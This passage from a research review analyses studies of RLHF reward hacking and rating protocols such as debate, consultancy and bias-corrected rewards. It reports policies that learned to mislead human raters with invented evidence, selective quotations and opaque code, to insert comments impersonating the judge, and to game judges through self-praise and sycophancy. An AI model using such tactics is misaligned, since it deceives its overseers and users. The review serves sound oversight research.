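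Carelessness doesn't explain the rise in errors. Programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Reading raters used the full three minutes with both policies, which is weaker evidence because the time limit could hide a difference in effort. The rise was also too widespread to be explained by a few gullible raters. The error rate rose for 71% of raters under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general one and 90% with programs. Paired t-tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is the least certain because it comes from ten raters.

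Raters also became more confident when they approved wrong answers. On the reading task, they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence, while on the programming task the increase was mainly at 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating these figures as probabilities, because they designed the programming bonus to discourage raters from answering 50%.

The study measured the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers that humans approved, only before and after training. These measurements can't show whether the FPR had levelled off by the end of training or was still rising, which a test of durability must determine.

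### Harder errors without added persuasion

A false positive rate can rise without any answer becoming more persuasive. If training mostly fixes blatant errors, the wrong answers that remain are the ones raters already failed to catch.

Suppose a starting policy gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Twenty of the errors are blatant, and raters approve 10% of them. The other twenty are subtle, and raters approve 70% of them. Raters therefore approve 2 + 14 = 16 of the 40 wrong answers, a false positive rate (FPR) of 40%. Training then fixes fifteen of the blatant errors and leaves every other answer unchanged. Raters now approve an average of 0.5 + 14 = 14.5 of the 25 remaining wrong answers, so the FPR is 58%. This 18-point rise is about as large as the one Wen and colleagues found for programs, even though training only corrected errors.

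To deal with this, Wen and colleagues computed the FPR only on questions that both the starting policy and the trained policy got wrong. In the example, those are the 25 remaining questions. The starting policy's FPR on them was already 58%, so the measured rise is correctly zero. For this comparison, they drew 200 of the 250 questions in balanced numbers from those that both policies got right and those that both got wrong, so each FPR in the table is based on roughly a hundred questions. They drew the other 50 from questions that only one policy got right, then reweighted the results to get approval and error rates for the whole distribution.

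Each question in the reading task has two options, so two policies that are both wrong must have picked the same one. Raters were therefore judging two arguments for the same false conclusion, which makes the comparison unusually clean. Wrong programs can differ much more. In one pair, the rater correctly rejected the starting policy's program, which passed 58.3% of the full test suite, but approved the trained policy's program, which passed 26.8%.

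A rough calculation suggests that selection contributed little to the result for reading. With accuracy near one half, the growth in wrong approvals given above implies that the FPR over all wrong answers rose by about 22 points under the task-specific reward and 17 under the general one. On questions answered wrong both before and after training, it rose by 24.1 and 23.5 points. If selection had caused much of the increase, the rise should have been smaller on these questions. For programs, where about a third of the starting policy's answers were correct, the same calculation gives a rise of about 22 points over all wrong answers, compared with 18.3 on questions answered wrong both times, so selection may have had a small effect.

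Scoring only the both-wrong questions doesn't rule out every explanation other than persuasion, because a more capable policy may make a subtler mistake on the same question without any training to persuade. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had fifteen models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Stronger models' errors were substantially harder to catch, but the difficulty of the question showed no clear relation to how often the checkers caught an error. If people behave similarly, matching on questions controls for difficulty but not for the policy's capability, which matters more. Greater capability is an unlikely explanation for the results of Wen and colleagues, because accuracy barely moved. It would be a serious alternative explanation in an experiment where training does make the policy more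 accurate.

The set of questions that both policies answer wrong also depends on how training turned out. Comparing approval on these questions is legitimate, but the result applies only to them. The comparison leaves out questions that the starting policy got right and the trained policy got wrong. Raters also see those wrong answers, which may be especially convincing or especially poor. Because each policy samples its answers, chance also affects which questions are in the set.

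In the table, the same starting policy has an FPR of 41.0% in one reading experiment and 46.7% in the other, presumably because the two trained policies got different questions wrong. An experimenter comparing a policy trained on raw feedback with one trained on neutralized feedback should therefore use the questions that both trained policies and the starting policy all got wrong. The FPR over all wrong answers is also worth reporting, because that is the rate a developer would encounter in practice.

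### A policy trained on correctness

Wen and colleagues also trained a policy on each task with correctness as the reward, a control that later experiments with model judges also use. Human raters judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy went up, approval rose slightly or fell, and the FPR increased much less than under the training rewards. This suggests that flaws in the training rewards, rather than reinforcement learning or greater accuracy in themselves, make wrong answers more convincing.

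The evidence is stronger for programs than for reading. On the reading task, the reward depended only on which option the policy chose, so the policy had no incentive to argue well. Its arguments were generally unconvincing, and raters often answered "not sure", which counted as rejection. Some of the low false positive rate may therefore reflect weak writing. This problem doesn't arise with programs, which come without a separate argument, and raters became more confident and better calibrated when judging them.

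In a test of a neutralizing protocol, this control roughly shows how much the FPR changes when the reward contains no error for the policy to exploit. A protocol whose FPR rises no more than that has done about as well as can be expected. But if the control's writing gets worse, as it did on the reading task, the control sets too low a standard for prose, and its FPR is too strict a target for any protocol that still rewards clear explanations.

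### What a uniform style could remove

The trained policies misled raters in several ways, only some of which concern presentation. The clearest example is that the trained policy's wrong programs were harder to read. Wen and colleagues found that they had fewer helper functions (named blocks that each do one job) and more complicated branching than the starting policy's. Raters could often find the mistake in the starting policy's programs by reading them, but they resorted to writing tests for the trained policy's programs.

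Wrong programs from the trained policy could pass all three to five tests that a rater wrote, even though the policy had never seen those tests in training. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test. The trained policy also made fewer of the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. A tool that reformats programs and divides them into functions might help a rater follow the logic, but it wouldn't change what the programs output, so wrong programs would still pass the rater's tests.

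On the reading task, most of the persuasion came from content. Both policies invented evidence, but the starting policy's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the trained policy's supported the option it had picked. The trained policy also quoted real lines from the passage selectively, which is harder to catch because a rater who looks up the quotation will find it. Other arguments led step by step to the wrong option through an invalid causal link. Putting every argument in the same plain style would remove any advantage from fluency and an authoritative tone, but it wouldn't remove the selective quotations, the bad inferences, or invented evidence like the billions in the open-access example.

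Consistency is harder to classify. The starting policy sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments defended one option throughout. An editor who smooths the prose might also remove such contradictions, making the starting policy's wrong answers more convincing. The FPR before training would then go up, and the rise over training would look smaller, even if the trained policy's answers misled people as often as before. An experimenter who reported only the rise would wrongly conclude that the protocol had prevented persuasion, when it had raised the baseline.

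The study does not show how much of the 24-point rise a neutral style would have prevented. Its account of the reading task relies on selected cases and raters' comments, with no count of how often each kind of argument occurred. Having new raters judge the same answers rewritten in a neutral style would give an estimate, though only from a static test.

### Missing stories in the training runs

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reported problems in the code behind the reading experiments. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) To extend the study, Chandna and colleagues first re-ran the reading task with the general reward. At first they got the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose while accuracy slipped. But their trained policies gave the same letter to about 98% of questions, A in some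 runs and B in others. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

The cause was in the code, which gave the policy only the first 482 tokens of each story during reinforcement learning, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. These judgments are imperfect but probably close to correct, since GPT-4o answered 95% and 92% of the questions in those sets correctly from the full text.

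The reward models had even less information, because they received the question, the two options and the policy's argument but none of the story. Ratings from people who could check the argument would have helped little, since the reward models had no story to check it against. For most questions, then, the policy couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so almost the only way left to raise the reward was to make the argument sound better.

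If the original trained policy also favoured one letter this heavily, the both-wrong questions were mostly those whose right answer was the other letter. Which letter is right has little to do with how hard a question is, so selection by difficulty would be even less of a worry. The experiment would also be a poor model of ordinary training, where the policy has some chance of learning the task.

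Chandna and colleagues then made several changes at once. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. They report that accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original it fell slightly, from about 52% to 50%.

They also rewrote the reward model's instructions, which deserves more attention than they give it. The new instructions separate quotations that match the story word for word from those that don't, and tell the reward model not to trust the ones that don't match. Invented quotations were one of the main ways the original policy had misled people, so some of the improvement in the repaired experiment may be due to its better rating protocol.

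To isolate the effect of the missing stories, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new instructions but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. They define reward hacking as a rising proxy reward with falling accuracy, so they conclude that it had disappeared. The result still counts as overoptimization under the definition used here, which includes stalled quality.

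This run also counts against Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the missing stories were entirely responsible for the reward hacking. The drop in accuracy didn't come back when the stories were missing again, so the older model or the original instructions must have contributed to it. They didn't separate the two. Each run took eight A100 processors about three days, and they could only do one at a time. The missing stories clearly mattered a great deal for whether the policy could learn the task, but how much they contributed to the decline is less certain.

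They re-ran one of the three settings but did not repeat the human study. Nobody has measured a human FPR on answers from the repaired policy. That policy still gets 28% of questions wrong, and training may have made those wrong answers more convincing, less convincing or neither.

Chandna and colleagues have milder doubts about the programming task. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384 tokens the policy could read. Its programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged it to write dense code that is harder for raters to follow. But they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect. They did not retrain the programming policy to check.

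### The reply, and what survives

Chandna and colleagues print a reply from the original team, who accept the description of the code but not the conclusion. According to the reply, the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. The study used a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known fault to observe its effects. The team says it never prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or rewarded deception itself, so it still regards the effect on human raters as unintended. The reply adds that training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They say they hid the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

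The point about intention is fair, because using a reward model that ignores whether an argument is true differs from instructing a model to lie, and developers can easily do it by accident. The defence of the setup as realistic is weaker. The ratings used for the task-specific reward model came from people in the earlier debate study, who were told to do their best without a time limit. They couldn't read the whole story either, but they had a tool that verified quotations, and some of them heard a debate between two sides. The reward model had neither. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the paper never mentions the shortened stories or the reward model's missing passage, and presents its training as standard practice, so readers couldn't know that it studied a deliberately weakened reward.

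No one disputes that people given the same time and sources approved wrong answers far more often when the answers came from the trained policies. Raters on the reading task had the passage, which the reward model lacked, and were persuaded anyway. So a policy can learn to persuade from an automatic reward that never checks its claims, and then persuade people who are able to check them, at least when they have only three minutes. The result for programs is better supported than the result for reading, because its reward came from running the code and the policy received most problem descriptions in full.

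Chandna and colleagues consider the underlying risk plausible but expect that the setup inflated the reported effects, which seems right for the reading task. The reward model there never had the information needed to judge the answers, and the policy usually lacked it too. The 24-point rise is therefore not a reliable measure of the effect under ordinary training, and it shouldn't serve as the expected rise for raw feedback in estimates of how much a neutralizing protocol ought to prevent.

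The episode also suggests three precautions for such a test. Before training starts, an experimenter can check that the policy receives enough of the source to answer, for instance by having another model answer from the same text. The reward model should receive everything the raters saw, including the source and any checks on quotations. Counting how often the policy picks each option takes minutes, and here it would have exposed the problem before anyone hired a rater. Without these precautions, a neutralizing protocol could fail simply because the policy could improve its ratings only through persuasion.

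## Two rating formats under the same persuasion pressure: debate and consultancy

Wen and colleagues tested one rating format at two points in training. Comparing how well two formats hold up against stronger persuaders requires varying both the format and the persuader's strength. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did this for debate and consultancy in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges in both formats read the arguments as the models wrote them, so neither is a neutralizing protocol, but the same design would work for one. The study used model judges to test many levels of persuader strength, while its human judges worked mainly at one level.

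### The two formats

The questions came from QuALITY, which Wen and colleagues also used, but here only the arguing models could read the story. The judge saw the question and two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

In consultancy, the experimenter assigns an answer to one model, which argues for it over three rounds while the judge asks questions. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and each writes its argument for a round without seeing the other's. Khan and colleagues assigned consultants the wrong answer about half the time, so guessing gives 50% accuracy in both formats. Consultants had up to 300 words per argument and debaters 150, which kept the transcripts equally long. Model judges had favoured longer arguments in early trials.

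A tool also checked every quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified. Judges were to trust only verified quotations.

### Raising and measuring persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues applied best-of-n to each argument separately. GPT-4-Turbo stood in for the judge and, like the judge, had no access to the story. It estimated how convincing each of the n drafts was, and the highest-scoring draft went into the transcript. In one example, a debater had to argue that a story's narrator didn't see a character called Gorb as a hero. GPT-4-Turbo gave that answer a probability of 99.98% after reading one draft and 95.4% after reading another, so the first draft scored higher.

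In critique-and-refinement, a second model with access to the story wrote several critiques of the argument, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the arguing model revised its text. This raised persuasiveness less than best-of-n did. Neither method used the right answers, so both optimized only for the judge's approval.

Debaters' strength was measured by Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted share of debates that the first one wins is

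1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of optimization, competed in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Each pair debated 291 questions from both sides, and Khan and colleagues chose the ratings that best predicted the win rates. Claude 2.1 without optimization has a rating of zero by definition. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, so it should beat unoptimized Claude 2.1 in about 69% of debates. Consultants have no opponent, so their strength is the share of cases in which the judge picks their answer.

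To measure accuracy, Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions.

### Accuracy as persuaders got stronger

With model judges, accuracy rose with the debaters' Elo rating and fell as consultants became more persuasive. The paper shows accuracy at each level as graphs, with no table of values. The rise under debate appeared with all three model judges that Khan and colleagues tried. They give exact figures for the strongest setting used with both kinds of judge, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16:

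| Judge | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The human figures for the two formats come from 21 people who made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

As n grew, consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more than consultants arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for right answers, so selection has less to improve. Their debate data fit this explanation. When GPT-4-Turbo scored 16 drafts of an argument, the scores varied much more for the wrong answer than for the right one, so picking the best draft discarded many weak arguments. In debate, the side with the right answer still had the higher Elo rating, and its advantage grew with the debaters' overall strength. This is presumably because the judge also sees the opponent's best evidence.

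Asking the model judge several times and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 4 points in debate but lowered it slightly in consultancy. Repeated votes cancel out random mistakes, so the judge's errors in consultancy were probably mostly systematic.

The upward slope for debate is weaker evidence about optimization than it looks, because much of the range in strength came from using different models. A more capable model may find better quotations without any single policy being optimized harder. GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 beat its own single-draft version in 77% of debates, but GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 won only 50.4% against GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-8. Single drafts also used a lower sampling temperature, which controls how varied the output is, so going from n = 1 to n = 4 changed both the temperature and the number of drafts.

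There is little evidence on how human judges' accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16, on 32 different questions. People judged these debates less accurately than debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which fits the trend found with model judges. But human accuracy was nearly the same for the two weaker debaters, although model judges had rated them 139 Elo points apart. People and models evidently differ in what persuades them, so Elo ratings from model judges are a poor measure of the pressure on human raters.

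### What accuracy hides in consultancy

In debate, the judge has to choose between a right answer and a wrong one, so the FPR is one minus accuracy. Using the table above, this is 24% for the model judge and 12% for human judges.

In consultancy, the FPR also depends on how often the judge agrees with the consultant. Let W be the consultant's win rate, A the judge's accuracy, and T the share of right answers that the judge accepts. With half the consultants arguing for wrong answers,

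W = (T + FPR)/2

A = (T + 1 − FPR)/2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

FPR = W − A + ½.

If accuracy stays flat while consultants win more often, the FPR must therefore have risen by the same amount as the win rate.

The equations also imply that A can't exceed 1.5 − W, since T can't exceed 1. A consultant who wins 90% of the time leaves the judge at most 60% accurate, and one who always wins leaves the judge exactly 50% accurate. Any graph of accuracy against win rate therefore has to slope down towards its right-hand end, whatever the judge is like. Khan and colleagues included the point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy when they fitted their line to such a graph. Accuracy also fell in their graph against n, which is better evidence of a decline because that graph doesn't have to slope down.

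### Durability as a slope

A rating format's durability can be measured as the slope of its accuracy against persuader strength. In these constructed figures, the accuracy gap between the two formats is small at low pressure and large at high pressure.

| n | Accuracy under format A | Accuracy under format B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

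With 400 questions per format, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so format B's 2-point lead at n = 1 could easily be due to chance. At n = 64, format A is 22 points ahead.

A consultant's win rate and a debater's Elo rating are on different scales, so a comparison of the two formats should use the same n, starting model and stand-in judge for both.

### Limits of the design

Khan and colleagues selected among the models' arguments but didn't train the models. Over three rounds, best-of-16 selection moves a policy about 5.5 nats in KL divergence, and reinforcement learning can move it much further. The models had also already been trained to be honest, and those defending wrong answers sometimes conceded. These concessions make the judge look more accurate than it would be against a determined liar, so Khan and colleagues chose their prompts by win rate instead of accuracy.

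Two-option questions with an assigned answer also differ from ordinary rating, where a policy chooses its own answer from many possibilities and may be right most of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that assigned-answer consultancy has been criticized as a benchmark and describes an alternative, open consultancy, in which the model picks the answer it argues for. Wrong answers then come from the model's own mistakes and may be more or less convincing than assigned ones.

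Without quotations, model judges became less accurate in both formats, because a model defending a wrong answer could invent a story to fit it. Judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they saw the arguments as well. So the arguments helped the wrong side, which is encouraging for protocols that remove them, although this was a static test at one level of persuasion pressure. Verifying quotations also can't reveal what a consultant leaves out. When human judges got a consultancy wrong, the most common cause (74% of cases) was that they couldn't get the consultant to reveal the key evidence against its answer.

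### When the persuaders are trained

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) replaced selection with training on the same dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately for each format using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the better-scoring of two texts. They considered Khan and colleagues' debate trend ambiguous among GPT-4-level models, and the consultancy judge too inclined to agree. Their judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model they had trained on earlier human judgments.

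Over DPO training, the model judge's accuracy rose by 4 points in debate and showed no trend in consultancy, where it averaged 68%. But the judge accepted the consultant's answer in 36% of cases before this training and 50% afterwards. If accuracy in consultancy didn't change, the false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, rose by 14 points, from about 18% to about 32%. In debate, the FPR fell by 4 points. The formats therefore moved 18 points apart in FPR but only 4 points apart in accuracy. The judge also accepted more right answers in consultancy, so some of the rise in FPR may reflect an initial bias against a small model's writing.

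To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues gave the judge two consultants' arguments side by side, one for each answer. Neither consultant could respond to the other. Accuracy in this "double consultancy" was 75%, close to the 77% for debate, so most of debate's advantage came from showing the judge both sides rather than from rebuttal. But accuracy in double consultancy didn't improve as the model grew more skilled.

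Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the persuasion worked on a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they had trained against. An experimenter testing a rating protocol can repeat this check with little extra work.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used full reinforcement learning to train a policy on mathematics problems. The policy chose its own answers. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was weaker than the policy and stayed fixed. In the baseline, the judge saw only the policy's solution. In debate, it also saw a critique written by a copy of the policy. The copy scored points when the judge rejected the solution.

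In the baseline, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones fell steadily. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. Under debate, the correlation persisted for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. It stayed near that peak while the baseline's accuracy fell.

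However, the same number of training steps didn't mean the same pressure. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Some of the judge's apparent durability may come from this slower training, though that wouldn't explain the higher peak. Plotting the results against KL divergence would help separate the effect of slower training from real durability.

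Debate also worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Simply showing the judge two solutions to compare did worse than the baseline, so the benefit of seeing both sides in Arnesen and colleagues' reading task doesn't extend to every paired format.

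In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by disabling its reasoning and limiting its reply to under fifty words. With an added round in which the policy rebutted the critique, the weakened judge's correlation started lower than the standard judge's under ordinary debate but fell at about the same rate. The policy reached nearly the same accuracy in both cases. They suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level, which supports judging protocols by that rate.

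Other results are less favourable. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the model judge with spurious objections. Gould and colleagues (2026) used best-of-n sampling instead of training and found that adding a critic helped, but optimizing the critic harder added little.

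### When the task or the judge changes

Debate's advantage is less reliable when the judge can read the same texts as the debaters. Khan and colleagues tested debate on ten benchmarks, with the same model as judge and debaters and the same information for each, and it beat the best single-model method on only one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate without training helps a judge model only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

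The best format can also depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement together. The collaborative format was 6.3 points better than debate with the weakest model judge, but 3.7 and 2.8 points worse with two stronger ones. A slope measured with one judge may therefore not hold for another.

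With human judges, debate has continued to do better than consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates, and from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with no hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies. The debate group started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve, but it finished about 9 points higher.

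Carro and colleagues' model judges had mixed results in the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the arguments without further training, so the study measures accuracy at only one persuader strength and doesn't show how it changes for either kind of judge as the persuader gets stronger.

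## Policies trained on biased and on corrected feedback

An experimenter can measure the gain from correcting one fault in an existing rating protocol by training two policies, one on raw feedback and the other on feedback with a known bias removed. Comparing debate with consultancy doesn't isolate that gain, because they differ in several ways at once. The bias can be removed during rating, as in a neutralizing protocol, or afterwards, for instance by subtracting the effect of length from a reward model's scores. Both arms need the same starting policy, prompts, number of labels, reward-model size and training recipe. The experimenter then scores both policies with the same gold label and compares them at equal KL divergence, as in the overoptimization experiments.

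If the protocol rewrites answers before people rate them, the reward model also has to score rewritten answers during training. Otherwise it could learn to predict ratings from features of the original text that the raters never saw.

### Rating each policy under both protocols

Each policy trained on ratings from one protocol and could learn to exploit that protocol's mistakes, so ratings under that protocol alone can't show which policy misleads people more. These invented figures, from questions that all three policies answered wrong, illustrate what ratings under the other protocols add.

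| Policy | FPR under the raw protocol | FPR under the neutralizing protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Trained on raw feedback | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Trained on neutralized feedback | 0.45 | 0.50 |

An experimenter who rated each trained policy only under its own protocol would compare FPRs of 0.65 and 0.50, a difference that mixes how persuasive the policies have become with how strict the protocols are. Under the neutralizing protocol, the FPR rises from 0.30 for the starting policy to 0.50 for the policy trained against the protocol, so residual persuasion is 0.20. A static test, which applies the protocol to the policy trained on raw feedback, would make the protocol look almost immune to persuasion, because that policy's FPR is only 0.35.

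The 0.45 comes from showing raters the neutralized arm's answers as the policy wrote them, which is how users would read them. It is just 5 points above the starting policy's figure, so most of what the trained policy learned works only on the neutralizing protocol. A figure of 0.65 would mean it had learned to persuade people in general. This check matters most for protocols that rewrite answers, because training then neither rewards nor penalizes the policy's own style, so that style can drift.

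In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about corrections to reward models. They construct four cases that share a fixed set of test answers and differ only in the starting policy. Every score on the test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the scorer knows each answer's true quality. Yet after optimization against the corrected reward, the outcomes range from a clean improvement to a loss of quality, and in two of the cases another bias grows. The experimenter can distinguish these outcomes by optimizing one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected reward, then measuring quality and the other biases in both policies' outputs. This method is guaranteed to work only for the biases the experimenter measures.

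### Selecting answers with a steered preference model

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of this kind, using best-of-n instead of training. It studied sycophancy, in which a model seeks people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The raw arm used the preference model, or reward model, behind Anthropic's Claude 2. This preference model was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. The corrected arm used the same preference model but added a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. Because the two arms shared every label and parameter, neither the amount of data nor the model's size can explain a difference between them.

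When choosing among up to 32 answers (2.5 nats by the best-of-n formula), the ordinary preference model consistently selected more sycophantic answers than the steered one did. Even so, selecting with the ordinary model reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing an answer to match a user's suggestion, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning against the same preference model, repeating the user's mistake became more common. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning again gave different results, though the policies and prompts differed too.

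A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues told a policy to agree with each one convincingly, sampled 4,096 answers, and had Claude 2 check whether the selected answer refuted the misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary preference model selected a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time at n = 4,096 (7.3 nats). An oracle that always preferred truthful answers selected a sycophantic one about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the available answers was truthful. So in about half of these cases, the ordinary preference model failed to select an available truthful answer. Across all 266 misconceptions, the steered model did somewhat better than the ordinary one but much worse than the oracle.

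Five crowd workers also compared each pair in a fixed set of these answers, without internet access. They usually preferred a truthful explanation to a convincing sycophantic answer, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. In the selection experiments, a model did the rating instead, and neither arm trained a policy.

### A known bias added to a clean judge

Experimenters can measure a bias's effect more exactly by adding the bias deliberately. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, an environment that does this with model judges. In CHERRL, Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against a rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge, built on the same model, checks for one feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 to answers that have it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains on the total. CHERRL records the clean score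 and the bonus separately, so experimenters can see how a policy trained on the biased reward scores under the clean one.

Wang and colleagues tried four biases:

- Lexical: the bonus goes to certain words or phrases, such as a closing that includes "feel free".
- Format: the answer has to follow a set structure, such as exactly three sections.
- Tone: the judge rewards kind or reassuring closing phrases.
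- Self-praise: the answer earns the bonus by commending itself or declaring that it meets the user's needs.

They tested each bias on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions, for a total of eight settings. They dated the start of exploitation to the first training step at which two measures had each passed a threshold. These were the average gap between the biased and clean scores, and the share of top-scoring answers with the rewarded feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

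| Added bias | Start on VerInstruct (odds ratio) | Start on HealthBench (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | none seen | step 68 (1.02) |
| Lexical | step 116 (1.09) | step 91 (0.91) |
| Format | step 301 (0.86) | none seen |
| Self-praise | step 478 (0.53) | step 460 (0.57) |

Policies exploited the lexical and self-praise biases on both datasets. The biased reward kept climbing while the clean reward levelled off or fell. The policies didn't exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench within the training time. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare in answers to such prompts for the policy to discover the bonus, and that longer training might change the result. These two results are therefore weak evidence that a judge with such a bias is safe.

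The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. It is the odds of finding the feature in answers with a clean score above 0.5, divided by the odds of finding it in the rest. On both datasets, the higher the ratio, the earlier exploitation began. Wang and colleagues attribute this to ordinary improvement, which makes the features of good answers more common, so the policy encounters the bonus sooner. This pattern comes from only six runs, but an experimenter can compute the ratio early in training, before any exploitation is visible, and use it to decide which biases to watch.

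Self-praise would have appeared harmless on both datasets in a test that stopped at step 400. Once exploitation began, the feature spread rapidly in every run except the one with the format bias. The policy probably had trouble producing that format, since it succeeded in only 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with 95 to 100% for the other three features. A more capable policy might have exploited the format bias faster.

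Making a bias smaller delayed exploitation but didn't prevent it. For the lexical bias on HealthBench, lowering the bonus from 1.0 to 0.5 and then to 0.3 moved the start of exploitation from step 70 to 91 and then to 133. A protocol that removes most of a bias could therefore pass a short test and fail a longer one.

The clean judge is a limited gold standard. When two of the study's authors hand-scored answers from 24 training steps, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. Any bias in the clean judge also still counts as quality, as bias in the gold reward models did. The correction is unrealistically good too, because Wang and colleagues knew exactly which bias they had added and could remove all of it.

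### Damage that a general benchmark missed

Wang and colleagues also tested the trained policies on separate benchmarks. The specialized benchmark was IFBench for policies trained on VerInstruct and HealthBench itself for the others.

| Training data and reward | Specialized benchmark | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| VerInstruct, no added bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
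| VerInstruct, lexical | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| VerInstruct, format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench, before training | 42.8 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| HealthBench, no added bias | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
| HealthBench, tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

The HealthBench results show why the experiment needs two arms. The policies trained with the lexical and tone biases finished slightly above the starting policy, so both runs would have looked like modest successes in a before-and-after comparison. But the policy trained without an added bias gained 4.6 points, and the biases prevented the other two from making most of that gain.

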